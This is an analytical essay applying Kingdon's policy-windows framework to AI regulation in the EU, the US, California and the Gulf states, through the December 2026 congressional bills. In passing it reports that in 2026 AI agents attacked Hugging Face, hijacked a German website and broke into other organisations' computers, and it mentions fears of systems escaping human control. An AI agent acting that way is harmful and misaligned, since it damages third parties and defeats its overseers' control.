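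ChatGPT's launch did not noticeably change how the European Parliament talked about AI in general. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer that examined parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 and found much the same narratives before and after the launch. Members already believed that AI could be governed and that Europe should regulate it together, so in 2023 a policy entrepreneur only had to get a category added to a bill they supported.

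The politics became less favourable in the second half of the year. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traces the change. Until June, the EU's lawmakers resisted heavy lobbying by the large American companies. Then two smaller European developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, won over their governments, and France, Germany and Italy pressed for lighter rules. Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to supply technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Only models that pose "systemic risk" need adversarial testing and incident reports.

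Wang's account is some evidence against the claim that Big Tech dominates every stream, since the firms with less money had more success. It does not refute the claim, because the larger companies also benefited from the lighter rules, and Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral the following February. But it suggests that a government's wish for its own AI industry can matter more than a lobbying budget.

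The remaining steps were formal. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it on 21 May. The EU published it as Regulation 2024/1689 on 12 July.

### The United States: attention without a bill

American officials were at least as attentive. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured regulation. From September Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held forums on AI with company heads, researchers and advocates. The problem stream and much of the national mood were favourable.

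Congress had no equivalent of the Commission's proposal. Members had introduced bills such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 and 2022, but these dealt with automated decisions about matters like credit and jobs rather than with general-purpose models. None was close to passing. Control of the government was also divided from January 2023, when Republicans took the House while Democrats held the Senate and the presidency.

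The United States did have work in progress inside the agencies. The White House had published a non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and NIST released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, built on these efforts. It gave agencies dozens of tasks, including writing more NIST guidelines, and used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Risk assessments, standards and reporting are the hybrid solutions that Schiff had found in the earlier documents, so if a policy window did open, the measures adopted were ones the policy stream had already developed.

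### What lasted

The measures of these years have fared very differently.

| Measure | Adoption | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Agreed December 2023 | In application since 2 August 2025; the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Agreed December 2023 | The EU postponed most of them in 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Biden signed it on 30 October 2023 | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
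| California's SB 1047 | Legislature passed it in August 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2025, Csernatoni (2025) already described a "deregulatory shift" in the EU, and the Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, according to Jean-Monnet-Saar, a European law site. The EU then delayed the high-risk rules, which the Commission had been preparing since before 2021, but the rules for general-purpose models, which owed most to ChatGPT, took effect on time. This is not what one would expect if ChatGPT had merely produced a passing panic. One practical reason for the difference is that the high-risk rules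 depended on technical standards that were not ready, whereas the general-purpose rules could rely on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which Uuk says more than twenty companies have signed.

The mixture was different in US federal policy, where some rules added after ChatGPT survived a change of president. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces the rules for the government's own use of AI. Agencies have had to list their AI systems since December 2020, during Trump's first administration. A 2024 memorandum added duties to notify people, let them opt out, and provide human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept the lists, appeals and human oversight but dropped the notice and opt-out duties.

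The states kept legislating, and Gaikwad and colleagues cite a rise in state AI laws from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Some of these laws have not lasted either; Colorado, for example, replaced its broad AI Act in May 2026, two years after passing it. Trump has also tried to use an executive order to bar states from regulating AI (Public Citizen, *Generative Influence*, 2026), but Congress has not preempted state AI laws.

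### Explanation or relabelling?

The framework fits the contrast between Brussels and Congress well. Attention to AI surged in both places in 2023, but only the EU, which already had a mature bill, passed a statute, as Kingdon would have expected. A researcher could have checked which legislature had such a bill before seeing the outcome, so the framework does more than relabel events. But two cases are too few to separate the effect of the bill from the effect of the institutions. EU legislators rarely abandon a major Commission proposal, whereas most bills in Congress die even when they are well drafted.

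California's AI legislation fits Kingdon's account of softening up surprisingly well, because a persistent sponsor redrafted a failed bill after objections to it. SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to follow safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. He also asked a group of experts for advice, and they reported in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used their work in SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

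The timing fits the framework less well. Newsom signed SB 53 almost three years after ChatGPT's release, when the president opposed such rules. A defender of the framework can say the original window stayed open in California, or that the veto or the federal government's retreat opened a new one. Nobody specified beforehand which of these to expect, so here the framework's vocabulary describes the events without explaining them.

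The revocation of Biden's order raises a similar difficulty. The new president could withdraw his predecessor's policy on the day he took office because it was an executive order, which a president can revoke with a signature, whereas repealing a statute requires Congress. The politics stream covers the change of president, but none of the three streams captures this difference between instruments. The framework can explain why Biden resorted to an order, but not why the order was so fragile, which depends on the constitution.

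Ronit Justo-Hanani's 2022 article in *Policy Sciences* offers a rival account built on such slower-moving factors. She traced the EU's digital reforms from 2017 onwards and, in Wang's summary, attributed them to competing interests, the EU's institutional structure and domestic preferences. The article appeared before ChatGPT, so hindsight about the launch could not have shaped it. It explains why the EU was writing a binding law in 2021 without a crisis to prompt it, which the framework can do only by identifying another window. Its account also extends to the concessions of late 2023, when France and Germany had domestic AI companies to protect.

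Interests and institutions change too slowly, though, to explain why the Parliament wrote detailed rules for foundation models in the first half of 2023 and not a year earlier, when the gap was already known. Explaining the timing requires something like a focusing event. The Council's text of December 2022, which included some rules for general-purpose AI but left the hard decisions for later, gives a rough idea of what the EU would have done without one. On this evidence, Justo-Hanani's factors better explain why the AI Act exists and how it was negotiated, while ChatGPT explains when one chapter was written and how demanding its first draft was.

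### The framework as a checklist

Answers like these depend on dates, drafts and a comparison, none of which Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) use in *AI Governance in the GCC States*. They examine the national AI strategies that the six Gulf monarchies published between 2018 and 2024, and assess each country's streams. They find a "strong alignment of all three" in the United Arab Emirates. In Oman, the problem and policy streams are aligned but the politics stream "appears weak", and Kuwait's politics stream lacks the drive to turn the country's strategy into action.

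The study is useful as a survey. It establishes that the six governments rely on strategies and ethical principles rather than binding AI laws, and its coders agreed well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it treats the streams as a checklist. Albous and colleagues don't say when a window opened in any of the countries, who joined a problem to a proposal, or which proposals lost. They also judge the politics stream largely by its results, counting institutions and investment as evidence of political commitment and missing plans as evidence of weakness. A weak politics stream therefore cannot explain why the plans are missing. They infer weak politics in Bahrain from the absence of a comprehensive national strategy, but later say that all six states have one.

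A sharper test would have been to compare the dates of successions, appointments and strategies across the six states. Herweg and colleagues tie political windows in autocracies to events such as a change of leader, a hypothesis that applies directly to these countries. Oman got a new sultan in January 2020 and Kuwait a new emir in December 2023. The comparison would not have settled the matter, but it could have produced evidence against the framework.

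## Timing AI advocacy by policy windows

Advocates of AI regulation have taken practical advice from Kingdon's framework: prepare now, because the next opportunity will be brief. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, made this case in 2026. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, makes a similar one. It starts from the economist's remark that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". The argument runs as follows:

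1. Large policy changes come mostly in policy windows.
2. Windows are short and hard to foresee.
3. What passes in a window is mostly what trusted people had already drafted.
4. Advocates should therefore build their proposals and relationships before a window opens.

### Testing the premises

The LessWrong post limits its claim to policies outside the Overton window, and its author gives Friedman's view about 90% credence. A commenter objected that the second Trump administration had changed a lot without any crisis. This objection doesn't apply to Kingdon's version, in which a change of government also opens a window. But the United States holds a federal election every two years, so almost any large reform will fall close to an election or a crisis. The claim that reforms come in windows is therefore not very informative unless somebody shows that reforms are rarer at other times.

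Windows vary in length more than the argument suggests. Congress passed the bank rescue of 2008 eighteen days after Lehman Brothers failed, and President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The law on health maintenance organisations, by contrast, took almost four years. Another reason for haste, according to gabsherm, is that AI itself is changing quickly. On most subjects, a coalition that loses can regroup and face much the same problem a few years later, whereas AI may be far more dangerous by then. This rapid change makes missing a window more serious, but it also means a bill drafted in advance can go out of date.

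gabsherm supports the claim about ready-made proposals with three laws. The first is the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the 2008 bank rescue, whose terms gabsherm traces to a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. This runs two documents together. Treasury staff wrote a longer contingency plan in April 2008, but the three-page bill dates from September, after Lehman's failure. The House voted down an expanded version, and the law that passed was far longer. The Treasury then put its first money into bank shares rather than the mortgage assets it had asked to buy, though the April plan had listed this as an alternative. Preparation gave officials a starting point and a fallback, but it didn't settle the terms.

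The PATRIOT Act fits better, since the Justice Department had wanted some of the surveillance powers in it for years. But an earlier attack and a ready proposal had not been enough to get most of a similar request through Congress. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, President Clinton asked for wider wiretapping powers, and Congress left most of them out of the law it passed the next year.

The third law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It drew on more than 80 recommendations that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in December 2020. gabsherm says the government implemented roughly 80% of the recommendations within five years. That is good evidence that preparation helps, but weak evidence that crises matter, because Congress passed about two dozen of the recommendations in its annual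 defence bill days before the hack became public.

All three examples are laws that passed, so they can't show how often preparation fails. A fair sample would include cases like the bill to extend background checks on gun buyers, which failed in the Senate in April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting. It would also include the improvised government responses that Hemesath and Wenzelburger describe.

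gabsherm concedes that all three laws came from relationships inside government. This is a serious problem for an argument addressed to outsiders. The Treasury and the Justice Department were asking for powers they would use themselves, and the Solarium Commission was a body created by Congress with sitting legislators among its members. gabsherm's advice is to get to know the congressional staff who draft bills, keep proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, and circulate a clear definition of the problem in advance. Paul Ellwood's work on HMOs suggests that an outsider can succeed this way. But the three examples support taking a job in government at least as well as they support lobbying it. Preparation is also less of an advantage if everyone prepares, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists.

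The LessWrong post also warns that although congressional staff are easy to meet and often agree in principle, an advocate who asks for something radical too soon may strike them as "not serious". This is in tension with Kingdon's softening up, which requires somebody to float ideas long before they can pass. A commenter gives what seems a sensible answer, that policymakers are usually receptive if the advocate admits that the aim is to shift opinion slowly.

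The conclusion is better supported than the premises. Advocates lose much less by drafting a bill and getting to know committee staff than by being unprepared, and both steps are useful in a scheduled window as well as in a crisis. But the evidence doesn't support saving all advocacy for a crisis.

### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people in AI policy expect a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to make governments act but short of a catastrophe. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked what happens if no such crisis comes in time. Another feared that people would not recognise the crisis when it came, because capabilities might grow gradually while companies marketed each new system as an ordinary release. Governments could also draw the wrong lesson from a crisis. They might treat an assassination by an autonomous weapon as a matter of arms control, or respond to mass unemployment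 with rules on automation that do nothing about systems escaping human control.

The usual reply is correct that advocates can prepare for a crisis without waiting for one, but this doesn't help if Congress would never pass the policies they want without a crisis.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten House members from both parties then wrote to their leaders about "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). These legislators recognised the incident as a problem of controlling AI, so the fear that nobody would notice a warning shot looks too pessimistic in this case. But Congress still passed no frontier AI law before the election, which suggests it was also too optimistic to hope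 that a warning shot would be enough.

### Did advocates spend the first window too early?

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Anton Leicht, then a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, criticized safety advocates for a different reason. He thought they had used the window after ChatGPT to ask for binding rules before the dangers were tangible.

In his view, this caused two problems. First, advocates lost some trust. They had used AI-designed pathogens to make the risk vivid, and some officials came away thinking the danger was more immediate than the evidence justified. Later evidence then suggested that current models posed limited biological risk. Second, rules about future systems are unpopular because they impose paperwork now for benefits that nobody can yet see.

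The legislative campaigns also had political drawbacks. Advocates in Europe ended up defending the whole AI Act to save the part they cared about, and the fight over California's SB 1047 created an organised opposition that would mobilise faster next time. Leicht would have preferred advocates to put their effort into government bodies such as the AI Safety Institutes, which test models and advise ministers. These bodies met less resistance, and their recommendations would be influential once the risks became concrete.

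Leicht says his argument assumes that danger will grow fairly smoothly, with warnings and further policy windows along the way. If danger instead jumps suddenly, the argument is less persuasive, and anyone who thought 2023 was the only chance should have pushed harder.

So far the condition has held, since the incidents of 2026 came as warnings and Congress took up the subject again. The rest of his case has a mixed record. He was right that Biden's executive order was at risk. But SB 1047, which he counted as a failure, led to SB 53 within a year of his essay, so the early push in California was not wasted. There is also little sign that old warnings made legislators ignore new ones in 2026.

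The US AI Safety Institute is a fair test of Leicht's alternative. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and gabsherm describes its new mission as narrower. But the institute outlived the executive order, and by December 2026 a leading bill in Congress proposed to give it extensive powers over AI companies. This supports Leicht, though it is hard to know whether the Biden administration would have created the institute without the wider push for regulation.

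### A forecast for the midterms and after

In early 2026, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) predicted a policy window, which is unusual in writing on the subject. Leicht expected deadlock until the midterm elections in November, because Democrats could get a better law and more credit for it by waiting. A brief window would open soon after the new Congress met in January 2027, when few members would be content to have done nothing about AI. It would begin to close around late 2027, as presidential candidates started campaigning on the issue and lost interest in settling it.

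The problem stream moved faster than he expected. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The attack on Hugging Face followed. On 4 September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May. The Senate was then in recess until 14 September.

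The policy stream was much fuller than in 2023. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, only seven weeks after releasing a discussion draft (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). It would require developers of the most powerful models to disclose risks, submit to independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating their own bill. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

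The obstacle was in the politics stream. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, wanted AI companies to regulate themselves, while Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, demanded immediate action. Republicans disagreed among themselves, and Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to win at least one chamber. Most members were about to leave Washington until after the election.

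The Senate talks gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, she reported disagreements over how far it should go. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window before the midterms was "essentially shut". On 29 September, Cruz said that his committee could not take up a bill until the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

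Kingdon's reasons for closure fit this episode only loosely. The incidents were still getting attention, nobody thought the problem was solved, and several proposals were available. The closest match is giving up after a failed attempt, but the negotiators said they wanted to continue. The approaching election seems to have mattered more. One party expected a stronger negotiating position in January, so the prospect of a scheduled window helped to close an unscheduled one. Leicht's forecast includes this cause of closure, which is missing from Kingdon's list.

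### Who declares a window open

Companies are policy entrepreneurs too. On 9 September, five days after the report about the German website, OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a statement by its chief global affairs officer. Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and asked Congress to pass them before it adjourned. The rules would apply to the few laboratories building the most capable models, but not to start-ups or most open models. He wanted "meaningful action over policy perfection".

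The timing suited OpenAI because a law passed that autumn would have come from a Republican Congress whose Senate negotiators were prepared to override state laws. A Democratic Congress would probably ask for more. But the statement also committed the company to things it could have avoided. Lehane endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to back, and accepted that development might have to slow or stop.

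Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that heavy spending could be the real reason OpenAI and Anthropic talk about slowing down. That is possible, but outsiders can't easily establish motives, and a company can be both short of money and worried about its models. It is more useful to look at what a company's preferred legislative text would require.

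On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act and found it weaker on the main points. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators could certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The bill would also override state frontier laws without letting the department set standards. Hashim granted that it had better provisions on company security and automated AI research, but feared that passing it could "slam" the policy window shut, as a token measure can. Anthropic replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

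To Hashim, the window felt "wide open" in mid-October, a month after Everett and Gold had called it essentially shut until the election. They may have meant different windows, since a subject can have wide attention even when no bill on it can get a vote. But anyone can declare a window open, and people with a bill ready are the most likely to do so.

### The new majority and its bills

Democrats won control of Congress in November. By 20 November their senators were debating how to regulate AI quickly, and one had proposed a select committee (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Two weeks later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared three frontier AI bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous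 ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who evaluates the models | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Government staff working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for models' unintended actions, limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A licence before any release |
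| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of them preempts stronger state laws. This is a large change from the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. The revised bill has also lost its Republican co-sponsor, Obernolte, though Trahan says they are still talking. The politics stream appears to have changed what the specialists were drafting, which fits poorly with the idea that the politics and policy streams run separately.

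Leicht was right that Congress would pass nothing before the midterms, but he deserves only modest credit for this. Congress passes few of the bills before it, so a forecast of inaction is usually correct. He deserves more credit for explaining why Democrats could safely wait, and for expecting the next Congress to want action. As late as 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the incoming majority thought AI was developing fast enough to require action.

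He was wrong about how AI would gain attention. He expected everyday concerns like jobs and child safety to drive it, and warned that "isolated frontier safety policy is rarely effective". Attention instead came when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and the leading bills deal directly with frontier safety. He also expected little policy outside Congress in 2026 beyond litigation over Trump's order on state laws. But by December, Hashim and colleagues were describing the administration's approach to new models as, in effect, a pre-release approval system, and a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

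It is too early to judge his prediction that a deal would include preemption. The three bills are mostly opening offers from Democrats. A law will need Republican votes in the Senate unless Democrats change the chamber's rules. It will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and his administration wants federal rules to replace state ones.

The same goes for the window itself, which Leicht thinks has yet to open. His forecast has dates, so it can be proved wrong. If no frontier AI bill reaches a floor vote in 2027, he was wrong about the window, and if Congress passes a major one midway through the 2028 campaign, he was wrong about when it would close. There are signs that the campaign may intrude sooner than he expected. *Transformer*, which published the comparison of the bills, ran a series that same week on AI in the 2028 election, in which Trahan argued that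 Democrats could not wait until the election to act.

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of it would not take effect for another 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If the act passed in June 2027, most provisions would start in December 2028, a month after the presidential election.
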